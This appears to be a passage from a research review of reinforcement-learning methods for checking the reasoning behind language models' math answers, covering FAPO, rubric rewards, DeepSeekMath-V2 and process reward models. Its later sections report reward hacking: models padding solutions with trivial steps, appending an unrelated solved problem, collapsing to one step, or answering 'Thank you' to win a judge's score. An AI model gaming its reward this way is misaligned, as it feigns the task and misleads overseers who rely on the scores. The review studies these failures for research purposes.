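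More rewards didn't help. Chen and colleagues fixed the proportion of correct solutions in each group, sampled 64 solutions at a time, and trained the model to imitate correct solutions from elsewhere, but the gap remained. They then compared how training on different problems would change the model. The changes were similar across easy problems, but those for each unlearnable problem were unlike those for almost any other problem. Learning from the rest of the training set therefore did little to improve the model's success rate on the unlearnable problems or the reasoning behind its occasional right answers to them. These results show that rewarding right answers can leave both the success rate and the reasoning largely unchanged. Chen and colleagues didn't measure *a* and *b*, so we can't tell from their results whether the theorem's condition failed on these problems.

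Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for internal signs that answer-only training had made a model better at recognising errors. They took 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B from a single training run, planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions to GSM8K problems, and trained simple classifiers to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. The classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for one type of mistake, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with no clear trend over training. The model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% during the run.

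This fits the view that training changes which solutions a model writes more than what it can recognise. But the first saved version in Bangera and Gupta's comparison already had 200 steps of training, and Wen and colleagues saw reasoning improve within the first 20 steps of their run. The comparison would not show a change that early.

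## Does penalising flawed reasoning during reinforcement learning work?

Training that rewards only the final answer has no effect on problems the model always gets right, so it leaves any flawed solutions to them uncorrected. An obvious remedy is to give a lower reward to a right answer that rests on a wrong step. Several groups have tried versions of this since 2025, and accuracy usually went up. Only a few also checked the reasoning. In those studies, language-model judges rated fewer solutions as flawed after training, but the human checks so far have been too small, or the differences in them too slight, to confirm the improvement.

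### Flawed solutions during training

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first measured how often answer-only training would reward flawed reasoning. Using Qwen3-32B to check solutions with correct answers from three starting models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B), they found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the solutions. When they then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers alone, its accuracy climbed steadily, but the flawed share of its correct solutions stayed near 30%.

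The line can stay flat even if solutions to individual problems become less flawed. When Ding and colleagues grouped problems by how often a model solved them, the flawed share was highest on the problems it rarely solved. As a model improves, it starts to get right answers on harder problems, which adds new flawed solutions while the old ones disappear.

In a first trial, Ding and colleagues gave correct answers with flawed reasoning the same reward as wrong answers. The resulting model improved more slowly at first than the answer-trained model but ended with a higher score on AIME 2024. They conclude that flawed solutions with correct answers are useful "stepping stones" early in training, when a model can't yet produce sound ones, but harmful later. Their method, FAPO (flawed-aware policy optimization), therefore changes how it treats these solutions as training proceeds.

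### Building a detector

Qwen3-32B was too slow to check every solution during training, so Ding and colleagues needed a smaller judge. They tested candidates on ProcessBench solutions that reached the right answer, using flaw labels from human experts. In the table, recall is the share of flawed solutions that a judge flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct.

| Judge | Recall | Precision |
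|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 97.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 91.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.8% | 85.1% |
| FAPO's trained detector (4 billion parameters) | 91.4% | 87.5% |

The off-the-shelf 4-billion-parameter model caught nearly every flawed solution but flagged too many solutions overall, often for trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction. Detecting that a solution is flawed, as this test requires, is also easier than finding the error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged 91% of the flawed solutions here, but in Zhang and colleagues' test it located the wrong step in only 66% of them.

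To train the detector, Ding and colleagues collected solutions with correct final answers from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and used Qwen3-32B to mark the first error in each. They ran it three times on each solution and kept only the solutions on which all three runs agreed. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these labels with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. When the model correctly judged a solution to be flawed, they subtracted the distance between the step it named and the labelled step, divided by the number of steps. For a ten-step solution whose first error is in step 4, the reward is 1 for naming step 4, 0.7 for naming step 7, and −1 for judging the solution correct. The penalty discourages the model from guessing "flawed" without finding the flaw.

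The detector's precision depends on how common flaws are. If the test used all 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with right answers, 31% of which are flawed, the detector wrongly flagged about 6% of the sound ones. If training reduced the flawed share to 10% and the detector's error rates stayed the same, more than a third of its flags would fall on sound solutions.

### A penalty that changes sign

FAPO gives a wrong answer −1 and a sound correct solution 1. A correct solution that the detector flags gets 0 instead of 1. Let *s*, *f* and *w* be the shares of sound, flawed and wrong solutions in the group that the model writes for one problem. The mean reward is *s* − *w*, so the group-relative advantage of a flawed solution is

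$$A_{\text{flawed}}=\frac{0-(s-w)}{\sigma}=\frac{w-s}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The advantage is positive while wrong solutions outnumber sound ones, and negative once sound ones outnumber wrong ones. Nobody has to decide when to start discouraging flawed solutions, and the switch happens separately for each problem.

The table works this out for three groups of eight solutions, the group size that Ding and colleagues used.

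| Reward and solution | 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | 6 sound, 2 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only: sound or flawed | +1.29 | +0.38 | 0 |
| Answer-only: wrong | −0.77 | −2.65 | – |
| FAPO: sound | +2.12 | +0.71 | +0.58 |
| FAPO: flawed | +0.71 | −0.71 | −1.73 |
| FAPO: wrong | −0.71 | −2.12 | – |

In the last column, where all eight answers are right, answer-only training gives no signal, while FAPO strongly penalises the two flawed solutions. But FAPO needs at least one solution of a different kind for comparison. If a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes in all eight attempts, all eight solutions earn 0 and FAPO gives no signal either.

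Ding and colleagues also varied the size of the penalty, which changes when training starts to discourage flawed solutions. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 with no penalty, 34.6 when this switch came at two sound solutions for every wrong one, 36.8 at the default of one to one, and 39.6 at one sound solution for every two wrong ones. (The penalty sizes they print for the 2:1 and 1:2 settings don't fit their own formula, which gives 2/3 and 4/3.) In this range, discouraging flawed solutions earlier gave better scores. Flawed solutions may still help at the very beginning, but this result suggests that the default setting starts discouraging them too late.

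### What happened to the flawed share

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-32B, trained once with answer-only rewards and once with FAPO. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The columns on flaws cover only solutions with correct answers.

| Test set | Accuracy | Flawed share, judged by Qwen3-32B | Flawed, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% → 42.4% | 15.5% → 7.1% | 4 → 2 of 20 |
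| AIME 2025 | 29.5% → 33.5% | 10.9% → 1.7% | 1 → 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% → 53.1% | 45.7% → 42.0% | 10 → 7 of 20 |

Both accuracy and judged soundness improved. If the two sets of figures describe the same solutions, the share of attempts on AIME 2025 that were both correct and judged sound rose from about 26% to 33%. FAPO achieved this without lengthening the solutions, and it added less than 20% to training time. It helped least on the multiple-choice questions, where a guess succeeds one time in four and the model had no training with the penalty.

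This evidence is weaker because Qwen3-32B both supplied the detector's training labels and judged the results. A model trained to satisfy the detector may have learned to avoid the flaws that Qwen3-32B detects while keeping those it misses. The human readers also found fewer flawed solutions after FAPO, 9 of 60 compared with 15 of 60. This drop of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is consistent with the judge's results but could be due to chance.

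### Dropping flawed solutions instead of penalising them

Ye and colleagues' method, PROF, uses a PRM only to choose which solutions to train on. If the model writes eight solutions to a problem and training will use four, PROF tries to keep two solutions with wrong answers and the two with right answers that have the highest step scores. One version keeps the wrong-answer solutions with the lowest step scores, so that training doesn't penalise mostly valid attempts, and another chooses them at random.

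Ye and colleagues also tried the obvious alternative of adding the step scores to the reward, but average accuracy fell to 47.3%, below the 49.9% of answer-only training, as the model wrote increasingly long and repetitive solutions. In PROF, the PRM only ranks solutions within each group of right or wrong answers, so higher step scores can improve a solution's chance of selection but can't increase its reward.

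Ye and colleagues also tested the parts of the filter separately. Most of the benefit came from ranking the right answers. Ranking only the wrong ones helped less, and dropping solutions at random was barely better than ordinary training. With a small Llama model, ranking both groups scored 22.7%, below the 23.6% from answer-only training, while ranking only right answers scored 25.4%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the PRM's scores for wrong answers are less trustworthy when the policy writes differently from the models the PRM learned from.

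As described above, the measured effect on reasoning was small, with a flawed share of 6% instead of 8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited the reasoning, and no people checked its audit. Because it came from a different developer than the PRM, it is less likely than FAPO's judge to share the training signal's blind spots.

PROF's design may explain why the effect was modest. It removes the reward for a flawed solution but doesn't penalise it, whereas FAPO does. PROF also has the fewest correct attempts to choose from on hard problems, where flaws are most common. If only one of eight attempts at a hard problem reaches the right answer, PROF keeps that attempt, however bad its steps are.

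### Marking the whole solution against a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a mark from 0 to 10. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric, which lists what a good solution has to establish and how many points each item is worth. In the example that guided Gemini, the task is to prove that four given points form a square. Stating a strategy earns 1 point, verifying enough properties earns 6, and concluding from them that the shape is a square earns 3. Proving only that the four sides are equal can't earn full marks, because the same is true of any rhombus. The rubric must also accept any valid method.

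Rubrics are meant to catch the failures that Mang and colleagues catalogued. They require a solution to check the conditions of each operation, cover all cases and connect each step to the next. A solution that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes should lose the points for a valid method, even though the answer is right.

Gemini then marked a large set of solutions against these rubrics. People checked 1,320 of the marks and considered 1,301 accurate. A 4-billion-parameter model trained to reproduce the marks became the rubric reward model, which scored every solution during reinforcement learning. In a test on solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning, it had an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a similar-sized model that had only a list of failure types and 0.38 for an ordinary PRM. But 17.6% of the correct-answer solutions to which it gave full marks were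 flawed.

Mang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems, one with the answer check and one with rubric marks. The most striking result came on AIME 2024, where Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning.

| AIME 2024, 1,024 samples per problem | Answer-trained | Rubric-trained |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| At least one right answer with approved reasoning (verified pass rate) | 26.7% | 62.6% |
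| Second row as a share of the first | 46% | 75% |

Of the contest's 30 problems, the number with a verified solution rose from 8 to about 19. Much of this gain came from solving more problems, whether or not the reasoning was approved, which also raised the ordinary pass rate by 26 points. Beyond this, the last row shows that when the rubric-trained model could reach the answer at all, it was much more likely to do so at least once with approved reasoning.

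The mix of errors also changed. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, unchecked preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that made no difference to the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this rise to longer solutions, which leave more room for mistakes.

The rubric-trained model made such a slip on the problem about a point's starting place. It proved that every two rounds return the point to its starting place, which settles the problem, but then miscalculated one position while checking its answer. The answer-trained model had reached the right answer by undoing only two of the six rounds. Both solutions count as flawed under a yes-or-no label.

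These counts leave out solutions that Gemini gave full rubric marks, because Mang and colleagues reason that a rubric can't correct a flaw it doesn't penalise. But a model trained on rubric marks probably produces more flawed solutions that get full marks than an answer-trained model does, so the exclusion could exaggerate the improvement.

### What human readers found

Because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks that trained the reward model, and judged the final results, Mang and colleagues also had people label a sample of solutions from both models. The sample came from four benchmarks and included only solutions that reached the correct answer.

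| | Answer-trained | Rubric-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-answer solutions labelled | 403 | 457 |
| Flawed, according to people | 152 (37.7%) | 153 (33.5%) |
| Flawed solutions that Gemini approved | 8 of 152 | 1 of 153 |
| Sound solutions that Gemini flagged | 41 of 251 | 52 of 304 |

Gemini was strict, since people considered 93 of the 388 solutions it flagged to be sound. But it was about equally strict with both models, flagging 16% and 17% of their sound solutions, and it approved fewer flawed solutions from the rubric-trained model. There was no sign in this check that Gemini favoured the model trained on Gemini's marks.

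The same labels also allow a direct comparison of the two models, which Mang and colleagues don't emphasise. People found almost the same number of flawed solutions from each. The rubric-trained model had more sound solutions in the sample, so its flawed share was 4.2 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of at least 6.4 points. The Step-KTO comparison had the same pattern, with 64 flawed solutions after answer-only training and 63 after training with step labels.

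This doesn't contradict the AIME result. The verified pass rate measures whether a model can ever solve a problem soundly, while the flawed share measures how often a correct answer comes from flawed reasoning. Only 71 of the human labels are for AIME solutions, so the effect there could be larger than average. And if rubric training replaced miracle steps with harmless slips, the reasoning improved without lowering the flawed share. Still, according to the labels, about a third of the rubric-trained model's correct answers come from flawed solutions.

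Mang and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't train a model on Gemini's direct judgment without a rubric, so the benefit could come from having a strong judge rather than from the rubrics. Having Gemini mark every solution directly would have cost too much, whereas a rubric takes one call per problem.

### Training on graded proofs

A proof has no final answer that a model can reach by luck, so the reward has to come from the reasoning. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek built DeepSeekMath-V2 around this idea in November 2025. They collected 17,503 proof problems from competitions, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a language model, called the verifier, to list a proof's faults and predict its grade.

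A verifier rewarded only for its grade could correctly give a bad proof a low grade while listing faults that weren't there, which is itself a right answer with wrong reasoning. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the grade, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average score for the quality of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed equally accurate.

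The proof-writing model must also grade its own work. If the verifier gives a proof the grade *s* and the model predicts *s*′, the reward for correctly formatted output is

$$0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m,$$

where *m* is the quality of the self-criticism. A worthless proof that the model presents as perfect earns 0. If the model identifies the same proof's faults accurately, it earns 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model thus gains by finding its own errors, and gains more by fixing them before it finishes.

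As the proofs improved, their faults became harder for people to spot. Shao and colleagues had the verifier read each proof many times and the meta-verifier check the verifier's objections. A proof passed if no reading produced a valid objection. This procedure replaced human grading in the last two rounds of training.

This project has better evidence of soundness than the others because mathematicians graded its final proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For these results, the model started with 64 proofs per problem, had each one checked 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

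A model trained on graded reasoning can produce sound proofs of hard theorems. The results don't show how much the grading contributed, because Shao and colleagues compare their model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, not with a copy of itself trained on final answers and given the same search. Part of the success comes from selection, since 64 checks will discard many bad proofs that the model still writes.

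### Methods that measured only accuracy

Other methods use step scores mainly to help models solve more problems, and their designers give the answer check priority because step scores are easy to exploit. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) presents PROGRS, which adds a bonus based on step scores to the usual advantage. For wrong answers, it first subtracts the average score of all the wrong answers in the group. In one example, a model maximises an expression in four variables by assuming that they are all equal. The reasoning is fluent but the answer is wrong, and the PRM gives it 0.736. The wrong answers in the group average 0.643, so the bonus is based on only 0.093. Wrong answers therefore gain nothing on average, but those with higher step scores still rank above the rest.

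With eight solutions per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of MATH-500 with PROGRS and 68.4% with answer-only training. Without the subtraction, it solved 67.8%, so the step scores helped only when they couldn't favour wrong answers overall. At 7 billion parameters, PROGRS scored best on three of six benchmarks. It trailed an answer-only run on the other three, including by 9 points on AMC23.

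Rezaei Ravari and colleagues don't subtract an average from the scores of correct answers, so a solution with flawed reasoning and a correct answer still gets a positive bonus. If the PRM scores the flawed steps lower, the bonus is smaller than it would be for a sound solution. The researchers didn't examine the reasoning, so nobody knows whether this difference affected it.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) restricts step scores further. It uses them only when every solution in a group is wrong, which happened on about 42% of MATH problems for the 7-billion-parameter starting model. Answer-only training learns nothing from such a group. To reward steps that lead to good later steps, VeriGate adds the scores of all later steps to each step's own score, then compares the sum with the average over the whole group. If any answer in the group is right, VeriGate ignores the step scores,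 so it never discourages a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning.

Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy improved by about 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model. This is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from AIME, where the score rose from 6.67% to 10%, which is one more problem solved out of 30. The plain average over the six benchmarks rose by 1.6 percentage points, from 42.0% to 43.6%.

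The VeriGate paper also claims better reasoning, based on scores from a second PRM that wasn't used in training. This PRM gave VeriGate's solutions an average score of 0.14, against 0.03 for a model trained directly on the first PRM's scores. The comparison shows that VeriGate's model is less tuned to one PRM's scoring, but it leaves out the answer-trained model, so it can't show that VeriGate reasons better than answer-only training. The second PRM was also trained on labels from Math-Shepherd's sampled continuations, which reflect the chance of reaching a right answer more than the validity of a step.

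*Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "reasoning quality" to mean a PRM's score. On this measure, the trained model scored 0.31 on AIME 2024, compared with 0.24 for the model it started from. But PRM scores were part of the training reward, so the model may only have learned to write steps that score well.

*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) does not use a process reward model (PRM) to judge steps, on the grounds that it would give the model being trained one more thing to exploit. The method cuts a solution off partway, samples several continuations and uses their average reward. A lucky guess gets little reward because most continuations guess differently. A shortcut that works every time on the problem, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, would still get full reward.

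### Does it matter which step is wrong?

FAPO's detector locates the first wrong step, but the penalty lowers the reward for the whole solution, as a low rubric mark or proof grade does. If one step in ten is wrong, training also discourages the nine correct ones.

Comparing solutions to the same problem undoes part of this damage. Suppose eight solutions to 16/64 all begin with the same sentence. Six then divide the top and bottom by 16, and two cross out the sixes. With FAPO's rewards, the six have an advantage of +0.58 each and the two have −1.73 each. The advantages for the shared opening add up to 6 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73, which is zero apart from rounding. Those for crossing out the sixes add up to −3.46, so training discourages the bad step and not the opening, even though no judge has marked which step is wrong.

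This works less well when solutions have little in common, which is often true of long chains of thought. It can also go wrong if a good step appears only in flawed solutions. For example, if the only attempt that finds the key idea for a problem also contains an unrelated error, the penalty makes the idea less likely too.

The best evidence that the location of an error matters comes from wrong answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Save the Good Prefix* that 88% of 3,000 wrong solutions began with at least one correct step, and that on average the first third of a solution was sound. Their method uses a PRM only to find the first error, then gives partial credit to the text before it and none to the rest. They report higher accuracy than both answer-only training and earlier methods that combine step scores into one reward for the whole solution.

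To show that these openings are worth saving, Liu and colleagues took AIME 2025 questions that a model had failed in all 32 attempts and had it continue from the sound openings of those attempts. For 8 of the contest's 30 questions, at least one opening led to a right answer within 32 continuations. But a question could have up to 32 openings, which gave the model as many as 1,024 further tries, so some of these successes might have come from simply trying again. The method also gives every right answer full reward, so it doesn't address right answers reached through flawed reasoning.

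Rewarding a model based on where its first error occurs can make its reasoning less complete. When Ding and colleagues set the reward equal to the share of steps before the first detected error, progress stalled as the model learned to leave out uncertain steps.

Locating errors is more useful when a program can check each claim. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to analyse chess positions in a fixed format, so that a program can extract its intermediate claims and compare them with a chess engine's output. The model receives a separate reward for each type of claim, with more weight on the types it still gets wrong most often. The paper reports that this improved both the model's moves and its reasoning, whereas training on answers alone, without the fixed format, led the model to rely on shortcuts. No equivalent of the chess engine exists for checking claims in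 ordinary mathematical prose.

None of these studies compares penalising only the bad step with penalising the whole solution when a mathematics solution reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. Such a test would need the same model and detector in both runs, and people to read the results. FAPO's detector already marks a step as flawed, so the main extra work would be the human reading.

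## How do models exploit rewards for steps?

When Ye and colleagues added step scores to the reward, their model wrote longer, more repetitive solutions and solved fewer problems. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without producing what the reward was meant to measure.

Models can exploit step rewards in two ways. First, judges make mistakes, most often by accepting wrong steps, and training makes the texts that are rewarded because of those mistakes more common. Second, the rule that combines step scores into a single reward creates incentives that models can exploit even when the judge makes no mistakes.

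### Training against the judge's mistakes

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that high scores usually go with good work early in training. Further training then moves the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the judge's training data, where its scores are less reliable.

Suppose a judge gives sound solutions an average reward of 0.90 but gives one kind of unsound solution 0.95. If the policy writes that kind once in 1,000 attempts, the mistake hardly affects the judge's benchmark results. But in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the extra reward of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the unsound kind by *e*<sup>0.05/β</sup>. This factor is about 1.6 if β is 0.1, but *e*<sup>50</sup> if β is 0.001, the value in two of the studies below. At that value, the policy would end up writing almost only the unsound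 kind if training went on for long enough.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. The score rose above 0.9 out of 1 while accuracy stayed below 4%, so the PRM gave high scores to solutions that were nearly all wrong. This doesn't show that the model's reasoning got worse, because a model this small can solve few AIME problems anyway. The exploit differed between the two PRMs tested. With one, the model learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. The other scored a solution by its weakest step, and the model learned to avoid errors by writing minimal text with almost no mathematics.

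### How the scores are combined

Suppose a solution has four steps, one of them wrong, and a perfect judge gives 1 to each correct step and 0 to the wrong one. The average is 0.75. If the model adds six trivial correct steps, such as restating the question, nine of the ten steps are correct and the average rises to 0.9, even though the error is still there. The table compares three ways of combining the scores.

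| Rule | Four steps, one wrong | With six trivial steps added | One trivial step and nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Weakest step | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Scoring a text by its weakest step removes the reward for padding. Padding becomes risky if the judge is imperfect, because the judge may wrongly mark any extra step as bad. However, a text with almost no content can score well because it has no weak step, as the last column shows.

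### Three exploits in ScalePRM

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a PRM that explains and judges each step, then gives an overall yes or no. The reward used no reference answers. They tried several ways of turning the verdicts into a reward, and the model exploited each one differently.

The simplest reward used only the PRM's overall verdict. Within 50 to 100 training steps, it reached its maximum of 1, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell almost to zero. The model had learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could already solve. In one example, the problem asks how many minutes a walk takes, and the correct answer is 204. The model answers 2.5, which is a walking speed, and then correctly multiplies a small matrix by −1/2. The PRM gave the whole response a 1.

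A format rule stopped the appending by setting the reward to 0 unless the solution had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. With this rule, the model solved an average of 47.4% of problems across six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for answer-only training.

Another reward weighted the overall verdict at 0.6 and the share of correct steps at 0.4. The model began to split simple operations into many small steps. In the four-step example, this padding would add only 0.06 to the reward, but group-relative training magnifies small differences. If all 16 solutions in a group get the same verdict and half are padded this way, the padded ones get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1.

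Rahman and colleagues show two solutions to the same problem, which asks for the number bases in which 17 divides 97. The model used 19 steps early in training and 39 later, and got the right answer both times. The longer solution also contains a mistake that the shorter one doesn't. When listing the divisors of 56 above 16, the model includes 14, then removes it two steps later. In a 39-step solution, one wrong step lowers the reward by about 0.01.

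Solutions also grew longer under a reward that ignores correct steps in failed solutions and wrong steps in successful ones. The summed version of Step-KTO treats these steps in much the same way at its first update. Rahman and colleagues explain that the PRM had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong, so the reward had few steps to ignore.

The opposite happened when they divided each step's reward, +1 or −1, by the number of steps in the solution. The model put whole solutions into a single step. If one flawless solution has one step and another has ten, the single step earns 1 and each of the ten earns 0.1, so the average over all eleven steps is about 0.18. Training encourages steps that score above the average and discourages those below it, so it favors the one-step solution over the ten-step one.

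Rahman and colleagues imply that a "step penalty" prevents both this collapse and the growth in length under the reward that ignores some steps, but they never define the penalty. They report no remedy for the reward that averages step scores, which gave the lowest accuracy of the four rewards they compared.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) saw a similar collapse in *Stop Summation* and describe how they fixed it. They first compared each step's score with the average step score in the other solutions. This penalised solutions with more steps, and the model ended up writing one enormous step. They removed the bias by calculating the comparison per token and dividing by a fixed maximum length instead of the number of steps.

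### Brief and cautious solutions

A judge can also push a model towards writing shorter solutions. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) tested two versions of step rewards on mathematics problems that include images. One added the average step score to the answer reward, and the other gave each step its own score. In both, solutions became shorter, with fewer steps, and accuracy on 500 held-out problems was lower than with answer-only training. The paper describes the resulting reasoning as more passive and more reliant on recognising familiar patterns.

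It traces the problem to the judge's training labels. In a solution with a wrong answer, the steps after the first error rarely lead to a correct answer, so the judge learned to give late steps low scores in general. A model could then raise its reward by stopping early. Both the judge's bias and the scoring rule contributed to this, and including the answer check in the reward did not prevent it.

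The proposed fix uses the step scores only to penalize sudden drops. If a score *p<sub>j</sub>* is followed by *p<sub>j+1</sub>*, the relative drop is (*p<sub>j</sub>* − *p<sub>j+1</sub>*)/*p<sub>j</sub>*, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 is a drop of 75%. A right answer earns 1, or 1 − γ if its largest relative drop reaches a set threshold. A slow decline over many steps may never trigger this penalty. A wrong answer earns 0 regardless of its step scores. With this reward, the 8-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks rose from 54.7% to 58.2%.

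### DeepSeek's objections in 2025

Problems of this kind were one reason why DeepSeek left PRMs out of its first reasoning model. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* listed them among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons:

1. It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
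3. A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, and cautioned that its failures with them did not prove the approach unworkable. It did use learned reward models for general qualities such as helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

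Ten months later, DeepSeek itself used a learned judge as the reward in DeepSeekMath-V2. Shao and colleagues avoided the first problem by grading whole proofs, and dealt with the third by accepting that retraining would take extra resources. Smaller projects, such as ScalePRM with its format-checked reward, have since trained models on step verdicts without the failures that DeepSeek called inevitable, at least during their training runs.

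### Which defences have evidence?

The best evidence on scoring by the weakest step comes from Cheng and colleagues, who trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. In standard reinforcement learning, each step is credited with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. With this rule, training collapsed at training step 25. The PRM gave high scores to opening remarks about how to approach a problem, so the model learned to write those remarks without solving the problem. By training step 80, average accuracy had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training.

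They then based the reward on the weakest step. Every step up to and including it received its score, and later steps received nothing. Training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. But at step 270 the PRM's reward rose while accuracy fell sharply, and the model began to answer "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its scores did not account for whether a solution followed. All their runs with PRM scores alone eventually failed like this, so scoring by the weakest step delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

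Weakest-step scoring can also help train a PRM. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains one on final answers alone, assuming that one bad step is enough to spoil a solution. Using only the worst step's score didn't work, because the PRM learned to judge the last step and gave trivial scores to the rest. A softer version that gives every step some weight, but worse steps more, avoided this. But the labels still treat every solution with a right answer as error-free, so they train the PRM to pass the flawed steps in such solutions.

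There is good evidence that keeping the answer check in the reward can stabilise training. When Cheng and colleagues added it for a tenth of their problems, training with weakest-step scores no longer collapsed, although runs with summed scores still collapsed at training step 25. PROGRS and VeriGate also give the answer check priority over step scores.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. The combination averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for PRM scores alone and 48.3% for the answer check alone. Almost all of this lead comes from AMC23, where the combined model solved nine more of the 40 problems than either other model. On the other four benchmarks, all three models averaged between 45% and 46%.

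Even the combination failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. At step 361, some solutions with right answers became long and highly repetitive. These solutions still passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from repetitive solutions helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed. The format rule in ScalePRM stopped the appending, but such rules also block only the exploits that their designers foresee.

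Retraining the judge is the more general fix because it can correct mistakes that nobody foresaw. In DeepSeekMath-V2, each round produced new proofs that were hard to judge, and these became training data for the verifier. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels used in the last rounds agreed well with expert judgment.

Mathematicians' grades for the final proofs suggest that the system didn't simply learn to fool its verifier. But Shao and colleagues report no run with a frozen verifier, so we don't know how much retraining it contributed. Wang, Tian and colleagues also warn that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other can end up with the same blind spots.

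In most of these studies, falling or stagnant accuracy revealed the exploit. Accuracy can't reveal solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. If a model learns to write such steps in a form the judge accepts, the step reward and the accuracy can both look good. Continuing to check final answers guards against wrong answers, but catching wrong steps still depends on the judge.

### How exposed is Step-KTO?

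Step-KTO trains on labels that are fixed before each round begins, so the policy can't adjust to new feedback from the judge during the round. In ScalePRM, by contrast, the PRM scored new solutions at every training step, and the model learned to exploit it in fewer than 100 steps.

However, the same judge labels the new solutions in each round, so its mistakes can build up. Suppose the judge always passes a certain wrong step, the policy takes that step in 10% of its attempts, and each round of training doubles the odds of taking it. The share of attempts with that step rises to 18% after one round, 31% after two and 47% after three. Fixed labels slow this process but do not correct it.

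Several of the exploits above would have little effect under Step-KTO. It doesn't combine the step scores into a reward for the whole solution, so adding trivial steps to a wrong solution doesn't improve its label. An empty solution fails the answer check. Step-KTO might still encourage padding, because trivial steps are easy to approve and training makes each approved step more likely. Longer solutions also contribute more labelled steps to the data.

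Lin and colleagues say the reference point for steps guards against a model earning reward merely by drifting away from the reference model. It reduces how strongly training reinforces a step that has already become much more probable, but it does so whether the step is sound or is a wrong one that the judge passed.

Step rewards are most open to exploitation in solutions with right answers. If the judge passes a wrong step in such a solution, as its lenient instructions encourage, the answer term and the step term both make that step more probable. Summing the step losses instead of averaging them would give more weight to all the judge's verdicts, whether right or wrong.

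The published results show no sign of serious exploitation, and the share of correct solutions that were flawed fell in every round. But three rounds is a short test, and another round with the same judge would be riskier than the first.

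## Does a valid chain show how the model got its answer?

If a step judge never made a mistake and training with its verdicts worked perfectly, every step the model wrote would be valid, but the steps still might not be how it reached its answer. A model that remembers that 16/64 is 1/4 could write a flawless derivation afterwards, and every step label would be positive because the labels depend only on the text. This is plausible, since Mang and colleagues found that a small model often had the right answer among its top guesses before it wrote any steps.

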